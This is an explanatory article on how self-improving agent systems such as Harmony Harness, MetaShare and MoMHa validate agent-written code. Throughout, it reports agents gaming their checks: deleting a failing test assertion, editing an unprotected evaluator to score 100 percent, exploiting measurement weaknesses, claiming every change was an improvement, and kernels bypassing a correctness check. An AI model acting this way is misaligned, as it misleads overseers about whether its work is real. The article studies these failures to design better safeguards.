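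The early stages in Hyperagents mostly test whether an agent's output is usable. When the task is to predict conference decisions, a child agent moves from 10 papers to the full set of 100 if it gets at least one right. Random guessing would pass 99.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰), so this threshold mainly removes agents whose answers the evaluator cannot parse. The initial agent scored zero for that reason, which Zhang and colleagues call an interface failure rather than a lack of reviewing ability.

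In a robotics task, the agent writes reward functions, which are programs that score a simulated robot's movements during training. A child agent writes three reward functions and gets three more attempts if at least one function earns a score above zero. If each function had a one-in-three chance of working, the child would pass about 70 percent of the time.

When a run includes both tasks, failing the first stage of either one stops further testing on both. The system then records zeros for everything the child did not attempt. A child that judged seven of ten papers correctly but wrote no working reward function would score 7 out of 100 on judging papers. The meta agent reads these results, so it could wrongly conclude that the child was bad at that task.

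### What the agents cannot change

Hyperagents runs generated code in Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox, with a restricted workspace and no general internet access. It also limits time, memory and computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses sandboxes and strict time limits too. Its code repository warns users that the system runs untrusted code written by a model. According to the warning, openly malicious actions are highly unlikely with the models used, but the code may still behave destructively.

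Agents in Hyperagents can rewrite the way they propose changes, but they cannot edit several parts of the system, including the evaluator that scores those changes, the task data, the language model and the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also could not change how the system chose parents.

In a separate experiment, the researchers let agents modify how parents are selected, starting from random selection. The average test score across two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the fixed, hand-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that fixing the rule limited the agents' performance.

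The researchers also withhold some test tasks from both the task agent and the meta agent and use them only for the final evaluation. The coding tasks used during the search have their own hidden tests, which grade the agent's work. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (September 2026) found that the staged coding tasks of both systems exposed hidden tests to the agents, and patched the leak.

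After a failed SWE-bench task, the Darwin Gödel Machine also deliberately shows the hidden tests to o1 when o1 looks for improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. The best SWE-bench agent also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the initial agent, which suggests that much of its improvement was general.

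Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that withholding test tasks prevents direct leakage but does not stop agents from gaming the training score. The search selects parents by their training results, or by validation results when there is a validation set. A change that exploits a weakness in those measurements can therefore spread through the archive even if it does not improve performance on the real task.

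Luck can inflate the scores too. Suppose 100 agents each have a true accuracy of 60 percent, and the evaluator tests each on 100 papers. The top score would average about 72 percent through chance alone. Testing on the withheld tasks would show that the top agent's accuracy was lower, but only after the search had chosen parents and used its budget.

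## Meta-Harness and Harmony Harness: import, interface and smoke tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine checks whether a new agent works by running it on ten real coding tasks, which costs money even when the agent is broken. Two systems from 2026, Meta-Harness and Harmony Harness, run cheaper tests first. They import the new harness, check that it has the functions the evaluator will call, and run it briefly on a few examples or against a simulated language model.

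### A short test before a long evaluation

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the coding agent Claude Code to propose new harnesses. Each harness is a single Python file that controls what information is stored, retrieved and put in the prompt for a fixed language model. Claude Code reads what it needs from a folder of earlier harnesses' code, scores and execution logs, then writes one or more new harnesses. The system checks each new harness's interface, evaluates those that pass, and adds their results to the folder.

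A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations, so a single wasted evaluation uses up more than 1.5 percent of the run. FunSearch, by contrast, could lose thousands of programs to crashes without much harm. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs.

To avoid such waste, Lee and colleagues recommend a small script that imports the module, creates an instance of the class and calls both of its methods on a few examples. In their text-classification experiments, a harness receives labelled examples one at a time and must then label new text. A test for such a harness might look like this, with invented names:

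```python
from candidate import Harness

h = Harness()
h.learn("fever and a dry cough", "influenza")
label = h.predict("high temperature and coughing")
assert isinstance(label, str)
```

The first line fails if the file contains a syntax error or needs a package that isn't installed. Creating the instance fails if the class now requires a setting that the evaluator does not supply. The next two lines fail if the proposer has renamed a method or changed its arguments. The last line checks the type of the output, which goes slightly beyond the recommendation. Output types also caused problems in AlphaEvolve.

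Lee and colleagues write that such a script catches most malformed candidates in seconds, but they do not report how many it rejected. The script costs little to run but may not be free, because `predict` will call the real language model unless the test replaces it with a stand-in.

A small test can miss code that runs only later. One harness from the text-classification search asks the model for a draft label, retrieves five examples that support the draft and five with other labels, and then asks the model to reconsider. The harness skips these steps and uses a simpler prompt if it has stored fewer than five examples. The script above stores one example, so it would never reach the main procedure, and a bug there would appear only during the full evaluation. Storing ten examples with several different labels would fix this.

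Code that handles its own errors is harder to test. The best harness in a search on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, runs a command to list the software installed in the sandbox before the agent starts work. The command has a 15-second limit, and if it fails, the harness carries on without the list. This protects the agent in unusual environments, but it also means the smoke test can miss a broken command. A harness with a broken command would score about the same as its predecessor, and the proposer could wrongly conclude that the list does not help. A better test would check that the list appears in the prompt.

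In the pseudocode, a harness that fails the interface check leaves nothing in the folder. In the Terminal-Bench search, however, the proposer had more information. It noted that one candidate "crashed before evaluation", so it could treat the idea as untested instead of as a failure.

### Why Meta-Harness scores candidates outside the proposer

Lee and colleagues advise using a separate program to score candidates and write the results to the folder. They recommend this for convenience, because running an evaluation is too simple to be worth the proposer's effort, and do not present it as a defence against cheating. The proposer's written instructions specify which files it may not modify. The proposer also never sees test results during the search, although the Terminal-Bench experiment had no separate test tasks.

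The Terminal-Bench search shows another benefit of separate scoring. The starting harness solved 64.4 percent of the tasks. The proposer gave a plausible explanation for each of its first six changes, but all six scored lower. The first change removed stray terminal markers from the model's input and added instructions to clean up at the end of a task. The score fell to 58.9 percent, and the proposer later concluded that the clean-up instructions had made the agent delete files it still needed. The third change kept the marker fix without those instructions and scored 63.3 percent, about one task below the starting harness, which could be chance.

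All six harnesses ran, so a smoke test would have passed them. A proposer that judged its changes by their explanations might have kept them all. The separate scores led the actual proposer to change its approach, and its seventh candidate, which added the list of installed software, was the best of the run.

### The three stages of Harmony Harness

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich et al., 2026) evolves harnesses for agents that write secure code. For each harness, the evaluator measures the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes functional tests and the share on which it withstands a known exploit. These measurements require building and attacking real software in containers, which takes most of the running time.

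The harness is a Python package containing prompts, tools, control code and its own tests. The evaluator imports only one class, `AgentHarness`. The proposer may rewrite any part of the package as long as this class keeps its interface. Every child must pass three stages of checks before evaluation.

Stage 1 imports the package and then each of its modules separately. Some modules load only when the agent needs them, so importing the main class would not reveal a syntax error in the planning module, for example. The stage also checks that `AgentHarness` still has the method that starts the agent and that the prompt template still has a slot for the task description. A harness without this slot might run normally, but the model would not receive the task.

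Stage 2 runs the harness in a stub environment, a stand-in for the real one. The harness must insert a placeholder task into its messages and turn a prewritten model reply into files. Stage 2 then runs the package's self-tests, with a limit of 300 seconds per test file. The starting harness comes with a self-test that runs the agent's complete tool-calling loop against a scripted stand-in for the language model. This test checks that the tool descriptions are well formed, that messages have the format each model vendor requires, and that the loop stops within its budget after changing the program.

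The message format matters because a vendor may require a result for every tool call. Suppose a rewritten harness drops empty results to save space. When the agent searches for a word and finds nothing, its next message has no result for the search, so the vendor rejects it. A general error handler in the harness catches the rejection, and the agent stops quietly without completing the task. The package imports correctly and never crashes, but it fails every task that includes an empty result.

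Yu and colleagues warn that without the self-test, a broken tool-calling protocol can give every candidate in a generation zero on both scores. One of their experiments had five candidates per generation, each tested on 30 tasks, so such a fault could waste 150 task runs. The scripted self-test finds the fault without calling a model, but only if its copy of the vendor's rules is up to date.

Without running the code, Stage 3 checks that the child still contains every named self-test assertion of its parent and that every function call matches its definition. Suppose an edit changes the definition of `build(path)` to `build(path, timeout)` but leaves an old call, `build(path)`, in a branch that runs only after two failed repairs. The stub environment never reaches that branch, but comparing the call with the definition reveals the missing argument.

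These static checks come last, although putting them first would save the time of running self-tests on a child that stage 3 will reject. Even the import in stage 1 runs some of the child's code before these checks.

Yu and colleagues do not report how many children each stage rejected. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, gives some idea of what short tests can find. Nearly half of the failures at its validity gate were crashes within one second, typically because the new agent misread its input or tried to install software in a read-only directory. A smoke test with realistic input and the same file permissions should catch many of these. The other failures came after substantial work, most often because the agent's own check rejected its output. Of 113 runs that passed the gate and received a grade, 33 had their scores capped for breaking a requirement.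 For example, some agents that answer questions about documents produced output with duplicate identifiers that should have been unique.

### A child that deletes a failing assertion

The self-tests belong to the package that the proposer rewrites, so the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it. Stage 3 guards against this. Suppose the parent has three named assertions:

- `tool_schemas_valid`
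- `every_call_has_result`
- `loop_stops_in_budget`

The proposer writes the child described above, which drops empty tool results. The child passes stage 1 because every module imports. In stage 2, the scripted model calls a search tool that finds nothing, and `every_call_has_result` fails. The system sends the error log to the proposer with a repair request.

The proposer could restore the empty results, but it deletes the assertion instead. The system repeats all three stages. Stage 2 passes because the two remaining assertions hold. Stage 3 compares the child's assertions with the parent's and rejects the child because `every_call_has_result` is missing.

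Comparing only the names of assertions would not show whether they still test anything. If the proposer kept an assertion's name but replaced its condition with one that is always true, the child would pass. Running the parent's original self-tests on the child would catch this, but would also reject a child that had changed an internal function for good reason and updated the tests to match.

The rule can also cause false rejections. A child may add assertions, and its descendants must then keep them. If one generation adds an assertion that the agent finishes within 20 steps, a later harness that works better with 30 cannot remove it. It would have to keep the assertion's name and change the limit, which is the same kind of edit that could weaken a test.

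### One repair, then rollback

A child that fails any stage gets one repair attempt. The proposer receives the failed stage's log, and the repaired child goes through all three stages again because a repair can break something that worked before. If the child fails again, the system rejects it and restores the last valid parent, so the next edit does not start from broken code.

A single repair attempt works less well when a child has two unrelated faults, such as a missing import, which stage 1 finds, and a mismatched function call, which only stage 3 can find. The proposer receives the first error and fixes it, but when stage 3 then finds the second, no repair attempt is left. Running the static checks even after an earlier stage has failed would give the proposer both errors at once.

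The risk grows with the number of edits. The proposer can plan up to eight steps for one child, and the system validates only the final result. If each step had a 5 percent chance of leaving a fault that the repair did not fix, a child with eight steps would pass about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸). When a child fails, the system discards all eight edits, including the good ones. Testing after every step would preserve more of the good edits but take longer.

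The system also rejects a child that passes every stage but is byte-for-byte identical to its parent. Evaluating it would waste money, and chance could make the copy look like an improvement. In an extreme case, where a harness has an independent 50 percent chance of solving each of 30 tasks, an exact copy would score higher than the original about 45 percent of the time. Results on real tasks vary less, because a harness solves some tasks almost always and others almost never.

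Changing a comment is enough to get past this rule, but a broader similarity test could do more harm. Yu and colleagues compared 465 pairs of evaluated harnesses and found almost no correlation between differences in code and differences in scores. Some pairs that were identical by their measure had very different scores. A threshold like ShinkaEvolve's, which sends very similar programs to a language model for review, might therefore discard small edits that matter.

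### Which files an edit may change

Harmony Harness divides edits into three types and gives each its own list of writable directories.

| Type of edit | Directories it may change | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `tools/`, `utils/`, `config/` | How the agent obtains or uses information from its environment |
| Skill | `skills/`, `prompts/` | One reusable procedure, with a condition for using it and a worked example |
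| Logic | `steps/`, `orchestrator/` and, for general edits, the main loop | The order or conditions of the agent's steps |

The system narrows the list further with a short language model call that checks whether the agent could find the relevant fact itself while working on a task. If so, the edit belongs in the general part of the harness and may not hard-code the fact. Otherwise, it goes into a part that loads only for the current benchmark. If the call fails, the system defaults to the general part, which has stricter rules.

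The software that handles the proposer's file operations enforces the list and reverses any change outside it. This is stronger than the written instructions in Meta-Harness. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, similarly uses a program outside the agent that accepts changes only to permitted paths, allows at most 12 changed files, and requires the program's own files to remain unchanged.

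Yu and colleagues also check the evidence behind an edit. Before changing anything, the proposer must diagnose a failure and quote at least 24 characters from the parent's evaluation files. The system confirms that the file exists and contains the quotation. If this check fails, the proposer gets one more try. If that fails too, the system discards the diagnosis and the edit goes ahead without it. The check prevents the proposer from basing an edit on an invented error message, though it can still draw a wrong diagnosis from a real quotation.

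The scoring files are outside the package. The system saves a copy of them before each edit and restores it afterwards, so no change to them can affect the child's score. To test whether this protection was necessary, the researchers ran the search without it and without the usual evaluation container. The agent edited the evaluator, and the reported score was 100 percent on every measure.

### Working code that makes the harness worse

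A child can pass every stage and still make the agent worse. In one run, Yu and colleagues found that a new skill fixed its target task but broke two unrelated ones. The skill specified a default behaviour with an exception, along the lines of "unless the spec says otherwise, return 200" (the web status code for success). The system now forbids skills of this form.

The smoke test could not have found the problem, because the scripted model gives the same replies regardless of the skill's instructions. The test shows only that the skill loads and the loop runs. A full evaluation would show a net loss of one task only if its 30 tasks included both of the broken ones.

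Even the full evaluation can give misleading results. In another experiment, the proposer could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the system accepted any child that did not reduce the share of tasks passing functional tests. The search reached 100 percent for both functionality and security on its 30 tasks, while the starting harness had passed both on 46.7 percent. The researchers then inspected the agent's code and found that it was not secure. The scoring files were protected throughout, so the harness had exploited a weakness in the measurement without changing the evaluator.

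*Infinity Machine* has a rule that might have stopped this. The system holds any candidate whose score rises by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for human review. The gain here was 0.53, which would have triggered the rule if it had come in one step, but not if it had come in several steps of 0.3 or less. *Infinity Machine* also tests candidates on tasks that were not used to design the change, and rejects any whose score on them falls by more than 0.03.

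Harmony Harness has another gate for changes that fit only the search tasks. A language model reads the difference between parent and child, along with the proposer's diagnosis, and estimates this risk from 0 to 1. The system rejects the child if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers do not show the judge the failed tasks because they found that, when it saw a real failure, it could justify any edit that addressed the failure and ended up accepting everything. They designed a test of the gate that plants known faults in real children, but the paper gives no detection rates.

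### An agent that approved all its own changes

A proposer that judges its own work has the same difficulty, since it already has a reason for every change. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured how reliable such judgements are. Their agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator the agent could not access calculated the sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the page size, the number of steps and the text length.

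After each change, a gate decided whether to keep it or restore the previous version. The researchers compared three gates, each in three runs of six changes, for a total of 54 changes. The site started at an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Who decided | Changes accepted that did not help | Helpful changes accepted | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
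| A separate, stronger language model | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The agent said all 54 changes were improvements, but 56 percent of them left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them. The gate that used the agent's own assessment therefore accepted all 18 changes it checked. In one of its runs, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added customer testimonials and similar features, and sign-ups fell to 91. Across the three runs, average sign-ups fell 19 percent from their peak.

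Part of this result follows from the design. The self-judging gate accepted any change that came with a claim of improvement, so it could reject a change only if the agent reported that the change was useless. The experiment showed that the agent never did. The simulator's perfect record is also true by definition, because the simulator determined both which changes were accepted and which counted as successes. With one agent model and three runs per gate, the final sign-up figures only roughly show how the gates compare.

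The separate model is the more informative comparison. It could read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and it was instructed to reject any change the evidence didn't support. It still accepted some bad changes and rejected some good ones. For example, it accepted a new banner and list of benefits as a clear improvement, but they made the page larger and sign-ups fell by 23. The model could measure the page's size but could not determine how much size affected the simulator's results.

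Park and Choi then tested the gates on a task with visible requirements. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The separate model now made no mistakes. The agent's own judgement was still unreliable, and half of the changes it approved met no additional requirement.

This suggests that something other than the proposer should decide whether a candidate passes, and that it needs access to the facts required to decide. Import and interface tests easily meet both conditions, because a short script outside the proposer can determine from the candidate's code whether a module loads or a method exists. Even a capable reviewer may be wrong about whether a harness will solve more tasks if they only read its code, so the evaluator has to run it.

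*TDAD* (2026), a tool that helps coding agents avoid breaking existing code, improved itself under rules of this kind. An agent made one change at a time, and the system reversed it at once if any unit test failed. Changes that passed were evaluated on 5 to 25 SWE-bench tasks with a read-only script, which had a checksum to reveal any alteration. The system accepted 4 of 15 changes, and the share of tasks solved rose from 12 to 60 percent, though the size of the gain is uncertain with so few tasks.

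The same gap between claims and results appears outside controlled experiments. Park and Choi describe a company whose agent worked on a web service for six weeks and judged its own progress. The agent approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed at zero or did not grow. In coding tasks reported by Jarmak, one model submitted work in every trial but passed an external test in only 44 percent of them.

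Independent measurement is also weak if it measures too little. In the website experiment, the agent once removed the email confirmation step. The simulator counted more sign-ups and accepted the change. The separate model had rejected a change of this kind because it would add unverified accounts, and a real company might well consider that rejection the better decision.

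## MetaShare and MoMHa: checks made without running the program

MetaShare and MoMHa, both from 2026, run their static checks first, whereas Harmony Harness runs them last. MetaShare requires a patch to compile and to stay within a size limit. MoMHa rejects harnesses that use forbidden functions or modules.

### Four tests for a patch

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) adds a shared memory to the design of Hyperagents. After the system evaluates a changed agent, it records a short description of the change and how much the score rose or fell. Later meta agents read the successes as ideas to adapt and the failures as ideas to avoid. In the full system, three meta agents propose patches to the same parent, each in its own container, and the system evaluates only one of the patches. A gate determines which patches are eligible:

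*V*(*p*) = I_apply × I_scope × I_compile × I_size

Each factor is 1 if the patch *p* passes that test and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes *V* zero.

| Factor | The patch passes if |
|---|---|
| I_scope | It changes at least one of two files, `task_agent.py` and `meta_agent.py` |
| I_apply | `git apply --check` succeeds, which means the patch fits the parent's code |
| I_compile | The two files pass `python -m py_compile` in a scratch copy that includes the patch |
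| I_size | The number of added lines plus the number of removed lines is between 5 and 300 |

The system tests scope first, then whether the patch applies, then whether the files compile, and it stops at the first failure. The stated order leaves out the size test, but its position affects only how long the checks take, because the system refuses a patch that fails any test.

Only the scope test covers the whole patch. Before the other tests, the system filters out changes to all files except the two agent files, so that notes or compiled files left behind by a meta agent don't cause a false rejection. If the patch passes, the child still includes the filtered-out changes.

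If every patch fails, that generation produces no child, and the archive and the memory stay as they were. Proposing three patches makes this less likely. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, all three would fail 2.7 percent of the time. At the same 30 percent rate, all three would probably fail more often than that in practice, because the meta agents edit the same parent after reading the same advice and may make the same mistake.

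### Three patches

Here is how the formula treats three invented patches:

| Patch | Scope | Applies | Compiles | Lines counted | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 changed lines in `task_agent.py` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 (pass) | 1 |
| B: 3 changed lines in `task_agent.py` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (fail) | 0 |
| C: 30 changed lines in `task_agent.py` and a new 90-line helper file with a syntax error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 (pass) | 1 |

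Patch A makes the agent ask its language model again when a reply is not in the required format. It passes all four tests, so it is a well-formed edit of moderate size, but the tests don't check whether asking again helps.

The gate may be wrong to reject patch B. In Hyperagents, the initial paper-reviewing agent scored zero because the evaluator could not parse its answers. Suppose patch B replaces one line of the agent's prompt and adds another, telling it to answer only "accept" or "reject". The replacement counts as one removed line and one added line, so the patch has three changed lines in total. This could be the most valuable edit of the run, but the gate rejects it as too short. Adding two comment lines would bring it up to the minimum.

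The meta agent's basic instruction is only to modify any part of the codebase, with no mention of these limits. An edit confined to one of the agent's tool files would follow that instruction but fail the gate, because it changes neither agent file.

The gate counts only 30 of the 120 lines that Patch C changes. It also misses the syntax error in the helper file because it compiles only the two agent files. According to Python's documentation, *py_compile* compiles only the files named explicitly. The child crashes when it tries to import the helper file at startup.

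The first stage of the evaluation would limit the resources wasted on that crash, but the crash could still leave a misleading record in memory. MetaShare writes a record only if the evaluation returns at least one valid score. If the evaluator reports the crash as a zero, the system could later list the idea behind patch C among the strategies to avoid without having tested it.

The size limit also ignores helper files, so a patch with a 5,000-line helper can pass, while one that adds a sound 200-line helper and three lines to call it fails for being too small.

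Bhutani and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They describe the gate as "a sanity filter on the agent sources, not a containment boundary", and say that the sandbox is the real limit on what an agent can do. Compiling every Python file in the child would catch patch C without running any of its code. Importing every module, as Harmony Harness does, could also reveal a missing package. Unlike Harmony Harness, MetaShare has no list of permitted directories, so a patch may change any file as long as it also changes one of the two agent files.

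New helper files are not rare. In one MetaShare run on the Polyglot coding exercises, all three patches in generation 20 created one, and all three passed the gate. The system applied a patch that chose a language model for each task, which in practice switched the agent from o3-mini to GPT-4o mini. The share of the 60 search tasks solved rose from zero to 50 percent. The researchers had not expected the agent to change models, but its sandbox allowed it.

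### A random choice among admissible patches

Every patch that passes gets a score of exactly 1, so the gate cannot rank them. The system picks one at random and leaves the evaluator to judge its quality. A language model could compare the patches instead, but Bhutani and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such judges are biased by the order and length of the options and towards text they wrote themselves. The separate model in Park and Choi's website experiment also misjudged some changes.

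The drawback of choosing at random is that the system discards the other admissible patches without testing them. In generation 20, two patches were for choosing between models and the third was for breaking problems into smaller parts. The system picked one of the first two, so the run gives no evidence about the third.

The same run shows that admission implies little about quality. A patch passed the gate in each of the first 19 generations, but none of the resulting agents solved any tasks. The last ten of these patches all used the same idea of generating several answers and choosing the most common one.

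To make the random choice repeatable, the system derives it from the generation number. It converts the number to text and passes it to Python's `hash()` function, but Python changes the results of `hash()` for text each time it starts unless the user fixes `PYTHONHASHSEED`. The choice is therefore repeatable within one process but can differ between runs.

A rerun that received the same three admissible patches would have a one-in-three chance of choosing the same one. A different choice would produce a different child, after which the archive, the memory and the later patches could all differ. Even if the patches stayed the same, the probability of ten such choices all matching would be 1 in 59,049.

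Using the generation number directly would fix this fault, but it would not make exact reruns possible, because most of the meta agents' output is random. Bhutani and colleagues consider that randomness a much larger source of variation than the fault. They do not claim that a run can be replayed exactly, and report the median of five runs instead.

### Why the results do not measure the gate

MetaShare had higher median scores than Hyperagents on every task. Its accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for Hyperagents, at predicting conference decisions, and 0.55, compared with 0.45, at assessing risks in company accounts. On the full Polyglot benchmark, MetaShare solved 34% of the exercises and Hyperagents solved 28%. These comparisons do not isolate the gate's contribution.

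The researchers took the Hyperagents scores for predicting conference decisions, grading mathematics and designing robot rewards from the earlier paper. Those runs lacked MetaShare's gate, memory and parallel proposals, so any of these could explain the difference in scores. For Polyglot and the accounting task, the researchers reran the baseline with the same gate, but with a single meta agent and no memory. The difference in scores on these two tasks therefore reflects the number of meta agents and the memory, not the gate.

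The experiments that removed components also kept the gate, and none of them varied the limits of 5 and 300 lines. The Polyglot results give indirect evidence about the gate. Three meta agents without the memory scored 0.28, the same as one, so having two spare patches in case the gate refused the first did not improve the final result.

The system logs the outcome of each test in every generation, but Bhutani and colleagues do not report how many patches failed. Running the same search without the gate would show how many evaluations the gate saves. Evaluating a random sample of rejected patches would give an estimate of the false-rejection rate, including how often the lower size limit removes a useful edit like patch B.

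### How AST-GUARD reads a harness

MetaShare's gate doesn't restrict what the code does, so a patch that deletes files would pass if it compiled. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, September 2026) extends Meta-Harness by searching for harnesses that are accurate, give safe answers and use few tokens. Unlike MetaShare, it scans each new harness for forbidden code before running it, using a static check called AST-GUARD.

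AST stands for abstract syntax tree, a representation of a program as nested parts. For the line `result = eval(reply)`, the tree contains an assignment, and inside it a function call with `eval` as the function and `reply` as its input. AST-GUARD searches the tree for forbidden names in particular positions. A text search for `eval(` would also flag a comment or a prompt that told the model not to use `eval()`, which matters because harnesses contain a lot of prompt text.

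The guard rejects a harness for any of these faults:

- It imports a banned module, such as `os`, `subprocess` or `socket`, which give access to files, other programs or the network.
- It calls a banned function, such as `open`, `exec` or `getattr`.
- It uses a banned attribute, such as `system` or `rmtree`.
- It has no `Harness` class with the methods `__init__` and `run`, which the evaluator needs.

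The rules depend on the type of task:

| Level | Tasks | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Writing code and database queries | A short whitelist of modules and a fixed output format |
| Minimal | Mathematics | `eval()` and `compile()` allowed for reading expressions, with the other function bans still in force |
| Light | Classifying text, multiple choice, checking facts and finding names in text | The standard banned modules and a broad whitelist |

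A whitelist permits only what is on it, so it blocks any module that nobody considered when writing the rules, whereas a ban list lets that module through. Mukherjee and Tanjim call the rules whitelists, but most of the rules they publish are bans. They describe the whitelists only by how strict they are, so it is hard to judge what a harness could still import.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 static checks on control programs written by language models. One check rejects any program that sets an attribute on an object outside an approved list. This catches functions that store a value on themselves and read it back in the next call, as some programs in the study's 52 runs did. Such a function can give different answers to the same input, so its score may depend on the order of the tests.

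### A refusal recorded as a zero

When AST-GUARD finds a violation, the system logs the rejected harness and moves on to the next proposal without asking for a repair. The proposer's instructions list the banned names in advance. A harness that passes must then run on three dummy examples with a stand-in for the language model. According to Mukherjee and Tanjim, this smoke test catches about 90 percent of malformed candidates in less than a second. The system then evaluates the remaining harnesses on 50 examples and drops those that score more than a small margin below the current best.

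About 30 of every 100 proposals pass all four gates. Some of the other 70 may have worked, because the last gate also removes working harnesses with low scores. The paper does not report how many proposals each gate rejected.

One experiment does show what AST-GUARD can cost. The researchers replaced the usual proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with other models on three tasks, and scored the results on a scale that combines accuracy, safety and token use:

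| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.239 | 0.157 |
| Coding | 0.606 | 0.000 | 0.372 | 0.409 |
| Refusing illegal requests | 0.530 | 0.709 | 0.953 | 0.797 |
| Mean | 0.413 | 0.236 | 0.521 | 0.454 |

GPT-5.4 scored zero on mathematics and coding because its harnesses for those tasks called `getattr()`, a banned function, and AST-GUARD refused them. On the third task, it scored higher than Claude. Its mean of 0.236 counts the refusals as zeros, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the model's ideas. Mukherjee and Tanjim conclude that the choice of proposer affects which strategies the search finds but not whether it succeeds, yet the search failed on two of the three tasks when GPT-5.4 was the proposer.

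This ban, which Google Cloud also recommends for AlphaEvolve, blocks harmless code too. For example, `getattr(config, "retries", 3)` reads a setting called `retries` and uses 3 if the setting does not exist. Static checks ban `getattr` because it can also look up a name built while the program runs, which they cannot detect.

A more precise rule could use the syntax tree to allow `getattr()` when the attribute name is written out in the code and is not on the ban list. Telling the proposer why its code was refused might also have been enough, since it can often replace the call with ordinary code. The researchers do not report whether GPT-5.4's harnesses would have worked without the ban, so it is unclear how many refusals were false rejections.

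### What a perfect score means

Mukherjee and Tanjim also scored harnesses on six static properties, such as whether the code parses and whether it avoids banned functions. MoMHa scored 1.00 on all 17 sets of tasks, which they say is true by construction because AST-GUARD removes candidates that break the rules. The score therefore confirms that the filter was on, but not that the rules cover every dangerous action or that the proposer rarely broke them.

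The Meta-Harness baseline averaged 0.62 on the seven sets for which it wrote its own harnesses. On two of these, finding names in text and writing database queries, every candidate failed to parse, so the baseline scored zero. Those two sets account for about three quarters of the gap between 0.62 and 1.00, so most of it comes from broken Python rather than dangerous code.

In a separate test of behaviour, a language model judged whether each harness refused requests that would be unsafe for a particular user while still helping with harmless ones. For example, buying tequila is fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with hepatitis. The baseline, which used a hand-written harness in this test, had a perfect static score of 1.00 but scored 0.569 for behaviour. MoMHa had the same static score and scored 0.781 for behaviour.

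The improvement came largely from better prompts and instructions. MoMHa's harness puts the user's profile before the request and includes an instruction to check the profile first. AST-GUARD has no rules about what a prompt means, so it treats careful and careless prompts alike.

### What static checks cannot establish

Some behaviour depends on values that do not exist until the program runs. In the mathematics tasks, a harness may pass a model's reply to `eval()`, which runs it as Python code. AST-GUARD can find that call, but it cannot check a reply that the model has not written yet. A harness that only needs arithmetic could instead use a small parser that accepts numbers and operators, and AST-GUARD could then keep its ban on `eval()`.

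MoMHa also limits the damage a harness can do by running it in a sandbox, in a temporary folder and without inherited credentials. Each harness may use at most 30 seconds per call, 300 seconds in total, 200 model calls and 100,000 tokens. A static check could not enforce these limits reliably, because a harness that retries failed answers may make one model call or a hundred, depending on the replies.

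More advanced analysis helps only to a degree. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that tools such as CodeQL can follow a value from one function to another. CodeQL could find that a model's reply reaches `eval()` through several steps, but it could not predict what the reply will contain. According to the same study, rules that look for patterns in code cannot detect missing permission checks or flaws that appear only at run time. Most tools also raise many false alarms, and the tools CodeQL and Semgrep often disagree with human experts about code written by language models.

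*From Language Models to Control Policies* includes a check for divisions with no protection against a zero denominator. This check can raise false alarms, because `total / count` would fail it even if the rest of the program guaranteed that `count` was never zero. Rejecting every program with an unprotected division would exclude some sound programs, but accepting them all would let through some that crash.

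Another option is to apply the rules while the code runs. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* describes a Python interpreter that goes through a program's syntax tree one operation at a time, so it can check each operation when the program tries to perform it. The interpreter also blocks imports that the user has not approved. With this approach, a violation may appear only after much of an expensive evaluation has run. The documentation also warns that no solution is completely safe.

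Static checks are weakest at recognising code that is valid but useless. A harness could return "accept" for every research paper without breaking any of AST-GUARD's rules. *From Language Models to Control Policies* has a check for constant outputs, which might catch a harness written to always return "accept". But a badly worded prompt could also lead the model to accept every paper. That harness's syntax tree might differ from a good harness's only in the prompt text, so the evaluator would have to run it on papers of varying quality to find the fault.

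## The AI CUDA Engineer: generated programs that passed a faulty correctness check

MoMHa's static checks leave the evaluator to find code that runs but does nothing useful, which works only if the evaluator can detect wrong answers. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. The company reported large speed-ups, then acknowledged that some of the kernels had bypassed its correctness check.

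### The announcement and the correction

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), published on 20 February, presents results for a system on 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had built KernelBench from operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For each task, the system translated the PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, and then searched for faster versions.

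The report claimed that 186 of the 250 kernels matched or beat PyTorch's speed. The median speed-up among those 186 was 1.52 times, and some operations ran at least 50 times faster. The company also released an archive of 30,615 generated kernels and described the 17,481 that had passed its check as verified.

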